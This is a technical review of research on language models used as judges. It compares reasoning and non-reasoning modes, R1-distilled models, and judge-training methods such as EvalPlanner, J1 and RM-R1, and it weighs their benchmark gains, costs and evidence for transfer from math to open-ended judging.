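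The study also reports that 8 of the 13 judges did better with reasoning on "general" tasks, but these tasks don't test open-ended judging. They involve choosing the right ending for a passage, working out what a pronoun refers to and avoiding common misconceptions, and they all have answer keys that the judge sees. The most striking gain, from 71.4% to 94.6% for Qwen3-4B on the pronoun test, is due more to the model's unusually poor score without reasoning than to a need for reasoning. Without reasoning, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 85.9% in ten tokens, and Qwen3-8B scored 93.8%.

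### What the reasoning costs

Estimates of the cost range from less than twice as much to hundreds of times as much, mainly because the studies count different things. Jayarao and colleagues estimated the arithmetic operations needed to read the prompt and write the judgment. For the 4B judge on chat pairs, reading took about 4.5 trillion operations in either mode. Writing took 0.83 trillion without thinking and 3.39 trillion with it. The ratio of the totals is

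$$\frac{4.50 + 3.39}{4.52 + 0.83} \approx 1.5$$

while the ratio for writing alone is about 4.1. Across the four splits, thinking multiplied the total by 1.8 on average but the cost of writing by 3.6 to 7.3. The paper's headline figure of under two times is the total. For anyone waiting for a verdict, the cost of writing is the better guide, because a model processes its prompt in parallel but writes one token after another.

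Zhang and colleagues found that the 1.7B judge used about 19 times as many tokens with thinking as without, and the 4B and 8B judges used about 6 times as many. The 4B figure falls within the range for writing in the other study, so the two studies agree better than their summaries suggest. Laddha and colleagues put the saving from a quick verdict at nearly 800 times, which is an upper bound because it assumes that the reasoning judge uses all 8,192 tokens and leaves out the computation for the prompt.

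Thinking was still a better use of computation than the alternatives that Jayarao and colleagues tried. Few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the prompt, raised the 4B judge's average by 4.5 points with seven examples, but took 8.2 times the total computation. Thinking raised it by 10.5 points with 1.8 times the computation. Taking a majority vote over three short judgments tripled the computation and added only 0.9 points. The gain from thinking therefore depends on the model using the extra computation for one longer line of reasoning.

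Since most of the benefit falls on a minority of pairs, a developer could save money by thinking only about those. Zhang and colleagues trained a router, a small network that reads a numerical summary of the prompt and responses and picks a mode $a$ for each pair $z$. Leaving out some refinements, its goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(z,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[c(z,a)\right] \le C$$

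where $\pi$ is the routing rule, $r$ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, $c$ is the cost and $C$ is the budget. A router trained on one mix of prompts can choose badly or overspend on another. To guard against this, the full method gives extra weight during training to pairs where the router does badly or spends a lot.

On data like its training set, the router matched or beat thinking on every pair, with roughly half the compute. It could beat constant thinking only because the non-thinking verdict is sometimes right when the thinking verdict is wrong. The judge could not do this routing itself, since it output "yes" more than 99% of the time when the researchers prompted it to decide whether a pair needed careful reasoning.

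### What switching modes cannot show

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their comparison that reasoning skills learned by solving problems transfer to judging. The design can't establish that. Compare the accuracy $A$ of a reasoning-trained model that thinks at length with that of the original model answering briefly. The difference has two parts:

$$A_{\text{trained}}^{\text{long}} - A_{\text{original}}^{\text{short}} = \left(A_{\text{trained}}^{\text{long}} - A_{\text{trained}}^{\text{short}}\right) + \left(A_{\text{trained}}^{\text{short}} - A_{\text{original}}^{\text{short}}\right)$$

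Comparing a trained model's judgments with and without written reasoning measures only how much the reasoning helps that model. A large gain doesn't show that the training taught the model to judge, because the original model might have gained as much when asked to reason at length. Transfer is also possible when the gain is near zero, because training on math could have improved both modes equally.

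Another limit is that the largest judge in these mode comparisons has 38 billion parameters, and in *Multi-Crit* the open-ended gains had disappeared by that size. A frontier model of late 2026 may behave differently, especially if developers can set how long it reasons instead of only switching reasoning on or off.

*SLMJURY* includes one comparison that comes closer to isolating the effect of training. Phi-4-Reasoning shares a base model with Phi-4 but had further training in reasoning. Both scored open-ended texts from 1 to 5 with the same limit of 8,192 tokens, although Phi-4-Reasoning always thinks before it answers and Phi-4 does not. Laddha and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the texts identically and about 0 when they are unrelated. On 80 conversations, the correlation with the scores of two much larger models was 0.21 for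 Phi-4 and 0.57 for Phi-4-Reasoning. On 1,600 summaries, the correlation with human ratings was 0.52 for Phi-4 and 0.48 for Phi-4-Reasoning. The reasoning-trained judge agreed much more with other AI judges and slightly less with people, but the kind of text could also explain the difference, because one test used conversations and the other used summaries.

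## Models trained on math and code, compared with the models they were built from

Comparing a model that had reasoning training with the model it came from shows more directly what the training does for a judge. Whitehouse and colleagues did this while looking for baselines for J1, a judge trained on chat and math pairs with constructed answers. They tested two Llama instruct models from Meta and two Llama models that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1.

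### Llama with and without distillation

The table gives percent accuracy, first for the instruct model and then for the distilled one. The last test, FollowBenchEval, comes from *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025). It has 205 pairs in which one response meets every stated constraint, such as a word limit, and the other breaks at least one.

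| Test | Basis of the labels | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE preference | Users' votes | 56.4 → 59.4 | 65.9 → 66.1 |
| PPE correctness | Answer key or tests | 54.7 → 58.4 | 65.7 → 71.1 |
| RewardBench | Mixed | 69.5 → 73.7 | 85.4 → 86.9 |
| RM-Bench | Errors and refusals | 54.0 → 69.3 | 69.5 → 80.8 |
| JudgeBench | Answer key or tests | 32.3 → 30.5 | 48.6 → 46.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | Stated constraints | 30.2 → 40.9 | 52.2 → 54.6 |

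The two halves of PPE are the easiest to compare because they are large and use the same metric. At 70B, the distilled judge gained 5.4 points on questions with an answer key and 0.2 points on users' votes, a ratio of 0.04. At 8B, the gains were 3.7 and 3.0 points, a ratio of 0.81. Taken at face value, most of the improvement carried over to users' votes at 8B, but almost none did at 70B.

The 8B models are not really a before-and-after pair, though. Whitehouse and colleagues write that the distilled models start from the same models as J1, which would be the instruct versions. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the starting point at 70B, but Llama-3.1-8B, without Meta's instruction tuning, at 8B. The 8B comparison is therefore between one base model trained on DeepSeek's examples and the same base model trained on Meta's. The distilled model may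 have won because it learned more about good answers, or because the instruct model was a poor judge to begin with. On PPE's correctness pairs, the 8B instruct judge reversed its verdict 44.1% of the time when the order of the two responses was swapped.

The 3-point gain at 8B is too large to be noise, and it probably isn't confined to math. About 16% of PPE's votes are on math prompts, so accuracy on those would have had to rise by about 19 points to account for the whole gain.

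The 70B pair is properly matched, but it is weaker evidence about preferences than the ratio of 0.04 suggests. If the two results are treated as separate samples, the 0.2-point preference gain has a standard error of about 0.7, so the real change could be anywhere from −1.1 to +1.5 points. There was also little room to improve. The best preference score that Whitehouse and colleagues report for any model is 68.3%, from a scalar reward model trained on 237,000 preference pairs, and the 70B instruct judge was only 2.4 points below it. The full R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 68.0%. On correctness, the instruct judge was 10.8 points behind R1, and distillation closed half of that gap. Closing half of the 2.4-point preference gap would have meant a gain of 1.2 points, which these data can't rule out.

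The table also doesn't separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning. This matters less for the preference votes at 70B, where the two together changed the score by 0.2 points. Unless one helped and the other hurt, neither had much effect.

The gain is largest on RM-Bench at both sizes, but the 70B figure may mix two metrics. Whitehouse and colleagues describe their RM-Bench scores as accuracy in a single order, while Saha and colleagues report the same 69.5% for the same instruct model as accuracy in both orders. One description must be wrong. If the instruct judge had to be right in both orders and the distilled judge in only one, part of the 11.3-point gain comes from an easier test. There is also no breakdown by split for the distilled models, so the gain could be mostly in math and code.

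Distillation should have raised scores on JudgeBench, since the benchmark's labels come from answer keys and the full R1 scored 68.9%. Scores fell instead, although at 70B the fall was only nine pairs out of 350, well within the noise. The test settings are a likely reason for the lack of improvement. Whitehouse and colleagues had their judges always pick the most probable next token and stop after 4,096 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the first setting makes long-reasoning models repeat themselves, and its own tests sample with some randomness and allow 32,768 tokens. The math examples in the distillation data average about 6,100 tokens, so if the 4,096-token limit applied to the distilled judges too, it would have cut off many judgments of hard problems before the verdict. The table may therefore underestimate how well the distilled models judge math and code.

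### What the distilled models learned from

The 804,745 examples used to train these models include a large general category, although most of the training text was reasoning and the models are often described as trained on reasoning.

| Domain | Examples | Share of examples | Average tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 395,285 | 49% | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26% | 7,436 | 36% |
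| Science and logic | 20,519 | 3% | 3,819 | 2% |
| General | 177,812 | 22% | 1,420 | 6% |

DeepSeek collected the math, code, science and logic examples by sampling several solutions to each problem from an intermediate version of R1 and keeping only the correct ones. The general examples cover creative writing, role-playing, translation and open-ended questions. Many come from the data used to tune DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. For some of these tasks, V3 also wrote reasoning before the answer.

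One published example is a request for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along", with reasoning that covers an underwater setting, a simple rhyme scheme and how to build suspense so that the last line comes as a surprise. A model that imitates thousands of such passages learns directly what makes writing work. This could make it better at judging other people's poems, and that improvement would not come from training on math.

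Even a clear gain on preference votes would therefore not establish transfer. The general examples could still matter even though they make up only 6% of the tokens, because there are 177,812 of them, which is a lot by the standards of this field. J1 used only 22,000 pairs. To settle the question, someone would have to distill the same Llama model again without the general examples and run the same tests.

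### Why imitating R1 differs from reinforcement learning on math

R1 itself went through reinforcement learning, but the distilled models did not. DeepSeek trained them only to reproduce the collected text, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(o_t \mid x, o_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $o_t$ is the $t$-th token of the example and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives it. The loss counts every token, so the model learns the teacher's phrasing, habits and opinions along with its mathematics. Under GRPO, the model writes its own attempts, and the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. A turn of phrase that has no bearing on correctness appears in good and bad attempts alike, so training has little consistent reason to change it.

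This cuts both ways for a judge. Copied opinions can look like transfer, while lost skills can hide it.

Huan and colleagues trained one base model on 47,000 math problems in two ways, by imitation of long reasoning and by reinforcement learning. Average math accuracy rose from 27.7% to 49.8% with imitation and to 53.8% with reinforcement learning, but imitation also weakened other skills. It lowered the instruction-following score from 69.2% to 42.3%, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. On common-sense questions about time, imitation lowered the score from 67.7% to 38.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 74.0%.

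On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot made-up content, the imitator scored 2.3%. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so the imitator must usually have failed to answer in the form the scoring program expected. The base model also scored below chance, so its 5-point rise after reinforcement learning may have more to do with answering in that form than with spotting made-up content.

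Huan and colleagues also measured how far training had moved each model's next-token predictions. On the instruction-following prompts, the divergence from the base model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after imitating short answers, about 15 times as large. One prompt asked for a resignation email. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking of 14 tokens in the output, while imitation changed the ranking of 158, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", words better suited to working through a hard equation.

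Their survey of other models supports the same conclusion but is less well controlled. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine models trained by imitation did worse than their starting points on the Transferability Index, compared with one of the six trained by reinforcement learning. However, seven of the nine started from instruct models, which already follow instructions well and so had more room to get worse, while all six reinforcement learning models started from base models, which had more room to improve. An R1-distilled Qwen model had the smallest loss of the nine, with an index of −3.1. The general examples in its training data may have limited the loss, but it was also one of the two imitation-trained models that started from a base model.

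The stages of R1's training offer some evidence about how reinforcement learning affects open-ended answers. *AlpacaEval 2.0* and *ArenaHard* are tests in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with another model's. The table shows how R1's scores on these tests and its accuracy on AIME, a math competition, changed during two stages of reinforcement learning.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
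|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly reasoning problems | 59.0 → 74.0 | 50.1 → 55.8 | 77.0 → 73.2 |
| Reasoning problems and learned preferences | 78.1 → 79.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

The reasoning-focused stage improved math a great deal but left the preference scores roughly unchanged, with one rising and one falling. The large gains in preference scores came when DeepSeek added reward models for helpfulness and safety in the last 400 steps. This suggests that a model learns what readers prefer mostly from preference data, but the evidence is indirect because writing answers that a judge likes is a different skill from judging answers.

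### A judge trained only on math pairs

Saha and colleagues ran a much more direct test, training judges in one domain and testing them in others. Their method, EvalPlanner, teaches a judge to write a plan for evaluating answers to the prompt, apply it to the two responses and then give a verdict. For each prompt, the model samples five plans and carries each one out eight times, four times in each order of the responses. The model first learns to imitate its own judgments that reached the right verdict. Direct preference optimization then makes correct judgments more likely relative to incorrect ones. No stronger model writes the judgments, so the judge can't be copying a stronger model's preferences.

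They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct once on 2,500 math pairs and once on 2,500 chat pairs. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

| Judge | Chat | Chat-hard | Safety | Math and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Trained on math pairs | 98.6 | 79.8 | 90.1 | 93.4 |
| Trained on chat pairs | 98.3 | 82.9 | 91.7 | 89.3 |

The judge trained only on math pairs gained 9.6 points on chat-hard and 7.3 on safety, about as much as the 7.4 points it gained on math and code. Its gain on chat-hard was three quarters that of the judge trained on chat pairs. The 3.1-point difference amounts to about 14 test pairs and has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so training on chat pairs may have had no real advantage there. Averaged over the four splits, the two judges score almost the same. They differ most clearly on math and code, where the math-trained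 judge gained 4.1 points more.

This is the strongest evidence for transfer so far. It is more striking because the math-trained judge nearly matched the judge trained on chat pairs, which had practiced almost exactly what chat-hard tests. In those pairs, as in most of chat-hard, the worse response doesn't answer the question asked.

The math-trained judge seems to have learned to work out what a prompt requires and check each response against it, which is useful far beyond math. But Chat-hard barely tests taste, and the untrained judge already scored 97.2% on the plain chat split, which left little room for improvement. The safety gain may just reflect a stronger preference for refusals.

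Some of the gain may also have come from the setup, because the untrained judge's scores come from a public leaderboard or an earlier paper, and its prompt may have differed. Still, the gain depended heavily on learning to reason about the pairs. With the same math data, the average across the splits rose from 84.0% to 86.2% when the judge learned to give only a verdict, and to 90.5% with the full method. The kind of plan also mattered. After the imitation step alone, judges that planned freely averaged 86.8%, while judges restricted to a list of criteria averaged 83.9%, no better than the untrained model.

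A high RewardBench score can be a poor guide to how well a judge predicts people's preferences, as another version of EvalPlanner shows. Saha and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 22,000 pairs, including more than 17,000 chat pairs with constructed flaws, and its RewardBench score rose from 85.4% to 93.8%. When Whitehouse and colleagues tested it on PPE, its accuracy had risen from 65.7% to 70.2% on correctness but slipped from 65.9% to 65.6% on users' votes. Since the chat pairs did not help the judge predict votes, it would be surprising if 2,500 math pairs did, although nobody tested the math-only judge on the votes.

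### Limits of transfer between checkable tasks

A model's judgment of its own ability can also be checked. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a question and decides, before attempting it, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. The researchers labeled each question by letting the model try it five times. A math question needed one correct attempt to be labeled "solve", while a multiple-choice science question needed three, because guessing succeeds more often on multiple choice. They then trained the model with GRPO, rewarding decisions that matched the labels.

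Reinforcement learning raised the quality of these decisions for Qwen3-4B from 0.51 to 0.80 in math and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both kinds of decision count equally. As in other cases, it taught the new kind of judgment with much less damage than imitation did. The model kept all of its problem-solving ability after reinforcement learning, but only 13% of it in math and 21% in science after learning to imitate the bare labels.

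Yang and colleagues also report that self-assessment transfers to domains and datasets outside the training data. This makes it more plausible that a model can learn something general about judging by training on problems with answer keys. But their labels depend on checking the model's attempts, so the method doesn't show whether a model can predict that its open-ended writing, such as a eulogy, will be dull.

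Even within math, a judge can do much worse when the answers come from unfamiliar writers. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 real exam answers by high-school students to 14 problems, and had language models write another 224 in the role of students. Four strong models graded both sets using the reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme. The table gives the share of answers that each judge marked at least two points above or below the expert's mark.

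| Judge | Answers by models | Answers by students |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

All four models did worse on the students' work, though the difference for DeepSeek-V3.2 is small enough that it could be due to chance. The marking scheme was clear enough to follow. When a second person graded 50 of the students' answers, the two human marks were identical in 82% of cases and never two points apart. No judge matched the expert's mark exactly on more than 38% of the students' answers.

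Mao and colleagues attribute the gap to the way students reason. The students' next steps were much harder for a language model to predict than those in the synthetic answers, and changing the style of the text did not close the gap. Transcription may have contributed, since the students wrote by hand and software converted their work to text, which was then corrected. Whatever the cause, a judge that improves on the benchmarks discussed so far may improve less on work by people, because models wrote most of the responses in those benchmarks.

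The researchers examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini's score was at least two points off. In 26 of them, the disagreement was over the severity of an error, often because Gemini gave partial credit that the marking scheme didn't allow. Another 20 involved gaps in the logic that Gemini, unlike the human graders, tended not to penalize. The prompt included the correct solution, but this was not enough to make Gemini weigh these faults as a teacher would.

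## J1: a judge trained on chat and math pairs with constructed answers

J1 is a family of judges that Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta trained by reinforcement learning on both chat and math pairs. Its scores on chat-hard and safety rose a great deal, and the paper presents it as a generalist that can judge answers with or without an answer key. About four fifths of the training pairs came from chat prompts, so these gains can't establish transfer from math, but they show what a judge learns when researchers have to construct the labels for open-ended prompts themselves.

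### From a prompt to a reward

The J1 team reused the pairs that Saha and colleagues had assembled for EvalPlanner. Saha and colleagues count 17,588 pairs from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and 4,141 from MATH, a set of competition problems. The J1 paper gives 17,000 and 5,000. The open model Mixtral wrote several solutions to each math problem. One that reached the known answer became the chosen response, and one that didn't became the rejected response.

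WildChat prompts come without answers, so the researchers needed another way to get a worse response and took one from *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024). Mixtral answers the user's prompt, and this answer becomes the chosen response. It then rewrites the prompt into one that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" and answers the new version as well as it can. That second answer becomes the rejected response to the original prompt. Wang and colleagues also tried asking for a bad answer directly, but the resulting judge averaged 80.7% on RewardBench, compared with 83.8% for the one trained using rewritten prompts.

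The J1 paper includes one such pair. A user asks whether a bag, a box and a table can stand in a line with the table right of the bag and left of the box, and the bag right of the box. They can't, because the first two conditions put the bag left of the box. The chosen response gives that answer. The rewritten prompt puts the bag left of the box and the box left of the table, which can be done, so the rejected response is "possible".

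During training, J1 receives the original prompt and both responses, with instructions to set out criteria, compare the responses, write a reference answer if that helps, and end with a verdict. Both orders of the pair appear in the same batch, and J1 generates five judgments for each order. A judgment earns a reward of 1 if it picks the response labeled as better and 0 otherwise.

Suppose four of five judgments are right when the chosen response comes first, but only two of five when it comes second. In the first group, GRPO gives each right judgment an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong one −2. In the second, each right judgment gets +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. A habit of picking the first response gains rewards in one order but loses them in the other, so it doesn't increase the total reward.

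Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a consistency reward, which gives the judge 1 only if it picks the right response in both presentation orders. On PPE's correctness pairs, this reward cut the share of the 8B judge's verdicts that flipped with the order from 36.8% to 28.7%, but accuracy in a single order stayed between 58% and 59%. The main published scores for the 8B judge match those of the version trained without this reward.

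### What a chat label records

The label for the pair about the bag, the box and the table only records which response answers the user's own prompt, so a judge can pick the right response by rereading the question or by solving the puzzle. The puzzle has a single right answer that a few lines of code could check, although the J1 paper calls its WildChat prompts "non-verifiable".

The example is probably not unusual. Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the WildChat prompts into categories, including advice, creative writing and role-play. They kept 20,582 prompts from the reasoning category because they expected these to be hard, and J1's chat pairs come from this set. Compared with WildChat as a whole, the set has a larger share of prompts about logic and science and a smaller share about relationships and entertainment. It therefore leaves out many of the prompts where taste matters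 most.

Sometimes the construction produces no real difference between the responses. In another published pair, a user asks for the difference in percentage between 16,200 and 12,000. Both responses reach 35% by the same formula, but one calls the result a percentage difference and the other a percentage increase. The judge gave both full marks for accuracy, then preferred "percentage difference" as the "more specific" term. Its preference matched the label, so the judgment became a training example. Pairs like this teach a judge to find reasons for an arbitrary verdict, though it is unclear how common they are.

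On one less tidy prompt, J1 is plainly matching responses to the request, which looks much like what the labels would teach. The prompt is about protective equipment against arc flash, a kind of electrical explosion, and limits the answer to qualified persons. J1 prefers the response that opens with this restriction and marks the other down for adding a point about training other people. It never checks whether either response gets the safety rules right. The authors picked this example, so it may not be typical.

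### Large gains on RewardBench, small ones on votes

The table shows accuracy in percent for the 70B judge and the Llama model it started from.

| Test | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | J1-Llama-70B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench chat | 96.9 | 96.1 | −0.8 |
| RewardBench chat-hard | 77.4 | 90.1 | +12.7 |
| RewardBench safety | 77.6 | 91.9 | +14.3 |
| RewardBench math and code | 89.6 | 94.9 | +5.3 |
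| PPE correctness | 65.7 | 72.9 | +7.2 |
| PPE preference | 65.9 | 66.3 | +0.4 |

The drop on plain chat is only three pairs, too few to be meaningful. The gain on chat-hard is real, but the 37 pairs that test general quality could account for at most 8.1 of the 12.7 points. At least 4.6 points must come from pairs where a response misses the instruction, and probably nearly all 12.7 do. J1 was trained on thousands of pairs with this same flaw.

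Human ratings were no better than constructed pairs for training a judge to do well on chat-hard. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on each for several rounds. After four rounds, the judge trained on human ratings scored 77.2%, and the one trained on constructed pairs scored 80.3%. The difference is close to the noise, but if chat-hard measured taste, one would expect the judge trained on human ratings to score higher.

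J1 gained 0.4 points on PPE's votes, or about 40 votes out of 10,200, which is well within the noise. This closed about a sixth of the small gap to the paper's best score, 68.3%. On correctness, J1 closed two thirds of the gap to DeepSeek-R1, the best judge in the comparison. The low ceiling on votes therefore can't fully explain why J1 improved so little on them.

The 8B model's average over RewardBench's four splits rose from 69.5% to 85.7% after J1 training. Before training, it scored 92.7% on chat, 46.1% on chat-hard, 64.4% on safety and 74.7% on math and code. The 16.2-point rise in the average equals a total gain of 64.8 points across the four splits. Perfect scores on chat and on math and code would account for only 32.6 of those points, so chat-hard and safety must together have gained at least 32.

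The 8B judge also improved on votes, from 56.4% to 60.3%, almost as much as on correctness (54.7% to 59.2%). This is the strongest evidence in the J1 results that training improved its ability to judge what people like, but I would not rely on it too heavily.

The distilled 8B model gained 3.0 points on the same votes without being trained on any of J1's pairs, so general improvement in a weak judge may explain much of the rise.

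A later version supports this reading. On a 2026 conference poster, Whitehouse and colleagues describe a judge built on Qwen3-32B, which already reasons at length before it answers. Training raised its PPE correctness score from 66.5% to 76.8%. The overall PPE score, which is the average of the correctness score and the score on votes, rose from 66.5% to 71.8%, so the score on votes was about 66.5% before training and 66.8% after. The largest gain on answers that a program can check thus came with almost no change on votes.

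Wang and colleagues had seen something similar with only the constructed WildChat pairs. Over five rounds of training, their judge's RewardBench score rose from 75.4% to 88.3%, while its agreement with human votes on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, rose from 77.8% to 78.9%. Agreement rose from 73.8% to 81.8% on coding questions but fell from 70.0% to 68.5% on writing and from 78.8% to 75.2% on role-play. These category figures are rough because each category has only ten questions.

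One result points the other way. On HelpSteer2, where people rate responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, the same judge improved from 65.5% to 71.0%. Constructed pairs can evidently help a judge agree with people. But the labels add up ratings on all five qualities, so a judge that got better at spotting mistakes would also score higher.

### The claim to beat DeepSeek-R1

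Whitehouse and colleagues write that R1 is still better on verifiable tasks but that J1 achieves "superior results on non-verifiable tasks". On RewardBench, the 70B J1 judge beats R1, a model almost ten times its size, by 90.1% to 83.6% on chat-hard and 91.9% to 86.4% on safety.

On PPE's votes, R1 scores 68.0% and J1 scores 66.3%. With this many votes, the difference is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Taking the majority of 32 judgments raises J1 to 67.0%, still below R1. The claim holds where a judge has to notice a missed instruction or apply a rule about refusals, but it fails on PPE's votes, the only test in the paper that records which response people chose.

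RewardBench is also the test that the researchers used to select their models, which gives J1 an advantage over R1 there. The size of the advantage from luck alone is easy to estimate. The standard error of J1's average over the four splits is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}} \approx 0.005$$

where $p_k$ is the accuracy on split $k$ and $n_k$ is its number of pairs. That is half a point. Choosing the best of ten equally good versions would inflate the score by about 0.8 points if their errors were independent, and by less if they were not. J1's overall lead over R1 is 2.7 points, so lucky selection can't account for all of it.

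Selection can also favor a version whose biases match the benchmark's labels. In two thirds of RewardBench's safety pairs, the refusal is labeled the better response, and the paper reports a single safety score instead of separate ones for harmful and harmless requests. Some of J1's lead on safety may therefore come from a stronger bias toward refusals.

### The same pairs with other training methods

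EvalPlanner provides a check on the selection problem because Saha and colleagues chose its checkpoints without looking at RewardBench. They used 150 held-out pairs each from WildChat and MATH, and their judge still did as well as J1. Both judges below started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and were trained on the same set of pairs.

| Judge | Training method | Chat | Chat-hard | Safety | Math and code | Average |
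|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlanner | Imitation, then two rounds of DPO | 97.7 | 89.5 | 91.7 | 96.1 | 93.8 |
| J1 | GRPO | 96.1 | 90.1 | 91.9 | 94.9 | 93.3 |

The two judges score within a point of each other on chat-hard and safety, which suggests that the pairs affect these scores more than the algorithm does. The number of pairs seems to matter less than their kind. An EvalPlanner judge built on Llama 3.1 reached 92.3% after one round of direct preference optimization (DPO) on 5,000 pairs, and only 92.5% after one round on all 22,000. Splitting the 22,000 pairs over two rounds, with fresh judgments for the second, brought it to 93.9%.

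The 8B results separate data from algorithm more clearly, because Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model on J1's pairs.

| 8B judge | RewardBench | PPE, average of both halves |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 69.5 | 55.5 |
| Scalar reward model | 82.6 | 57.5 |
| EvalPlanner | 83.0 | 54.1 |
| J1 | 85.7 | 59.8 |

The scalar model improved by 13.1 points on RewardBench, compared with 16.2 for J1. Training on the pairs can therefore produce most of the improvement without any written reasoning, though the scalar model has the advantage of scoring each response separately, so it can't favor a response because of its position. J1's reasoning is fairly short, settling at around 500 tokens for most versions.

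The algorithm made more difference on PPE. EvalPlanner gained 13.5 points on RewardBench at 8B but did slightly worse than the untrained model on both halves of PPE, with 55.5% on votes and 52.8% on correctness. J1 improved on both. The small model seems to have learned something about judging from reinforcement learning that it did not learn from DPO, even though both methods used the same labels. Saha and colleagues developed EvalPlanner on 70B models, so the 8B results may understate how well it works. At 70B, J1 led EvalPlanner by 2.7 points on correctness and 0.7 on votes.

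Small differences between these judges deserve little weight. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one version of the 8B judge with a penalty for wrong verdicts and another without it. Under GRPO, both versions should have received nearly the same training signal. Their scores on PPE and RewardBench were within 0.3 points of each other, but on RM-Bench the version with the penalty scored 70.8% and the other 73.4%. Training the same judge twice can evidently produce a gap of two or three points on that benchmark.

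### Whether the math pairs or the chat pairs did the work

The J1 paper doesn't separate the effect of its math pairs from that of its chat pairs. Its ablations vary the rewards, the prompt, the form of the verdict and the penalties used in training, one at a time, but every version is trained on both kinds of pairs.

EvalPlanner's single-domain runs are the nearest substitute. In those runs, training on math pairs alone raised the chat-hard score by 9.6 points. Wang and colleagues got a different result in an older experiment, in which they trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on one source of pairs at a time. Their RewardBench results follow.

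| Training pairs | Chat | Chat-hard | Safety | Math and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Grade-school math | 96.1 | 58.8 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| WildChat coding prompts | 96.6 | 55.9 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
| WildChat reasoning prompts | 97.5 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |

In Wang's experiment, the math pairs did not improve the chat-hard score, while the reasoning prompts from WildChat raised it by 11.7 points. The training method may explain why this conflicts with EvalPlanner's result. Wang's judge only learned to imitate its correct judgments, while EvalPlanner also learned to avoid its incorrect ones, and that second step produced much of its gain. Wang's experiment also used easier math problems and an older starting model. J1 is closer to EvalPlanner because it learns from both right and wrong judgments, so its math pairs may well have helped on chat-hard.

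Wang and colleagues selected the coding prompts from WildChat in the same way as the reasoning prompts, but training on them did not improve performance on chat-hard. Practice with rewritten prompts at spotting an answer to the wrong question apparently transfers only when the questions are varied enough, or close enough to those in the test.

Safety scores rose by at least 10 points in every run, including the one on grade-school math, which has no harmful requests. J1's 14.3-point safety gain therefore doesn't require anything specific to its chat data. Perhaps the untrained Llama judges tended to favor whichever response attempted the task, and almost any training in comparing responses reduced that bias.

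A cleaner experiment would train J1 with GRPO separately on the 4,141 math pairs, on an equal number of chat pairs, and on a mixture of the same size. The 8B model would be the better choice because training on the full mixture changed its score on users' votes by 3.9 points. The change at 70B was only 0.4 points, which leaves little to attribute to either math or chat.

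## RM-R1: the same judge training from two starting points

J1 learned mostly from chat pairs, whereas about two thirds of the training pairs for RM-R1, a judge from Chen and colleagues, involve math, code or other reasoning problems. They trained RM-R1 from both Qwen2.5 instruct models and the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. If long practice on math and code makes a model a better judge of open-ended answers, the judges built on the distilled models should lead on chat and safety as well as on math. At the two larger sizes, they lead clearly on math and code but are about level or slightly behind on most other tests. The two groups also differ in other ways, so these results may not come from the starting points alone.

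### Criteria for chat, solutions for math

The judges that start from instruct models first classify each request as "reasoning" or "chat". Reasoning covers math, code and anything that needs domain knowledge or several steps of inference. Chat covers conversation, rewriting for style, general help and safety. For a reasoning request, the judge solves the problem itself and then checks both responses against its solution. For a chat request, it writes criteria suited to the request, weights them, explains the weights and compares the responses on each criterion. In both cases, it ends by choosing response A or B.

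To teach this procedure, Chen and colleagues had o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write assessments for about 8,700 pairs. They told both models which response the label favored and instructed them to justify that choice. They then trained the judge to imitate these assessments, which the paper calls reasoning traces, and trained it further with GRPO on about 64,000 pairs. The judge wrote seven judgments for each pair, and each judgment received a reward of +1 if its verdict matched the label and −1 otherwise. The reward does not depend on the criteria or the worked solution.

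The judges that start from the R1-distilled models skip the imitation stage because those models already reason at length. They are trained directly with GRPO on all the pairs, using a simpler prompt without instructions to classify the request or write criteria.

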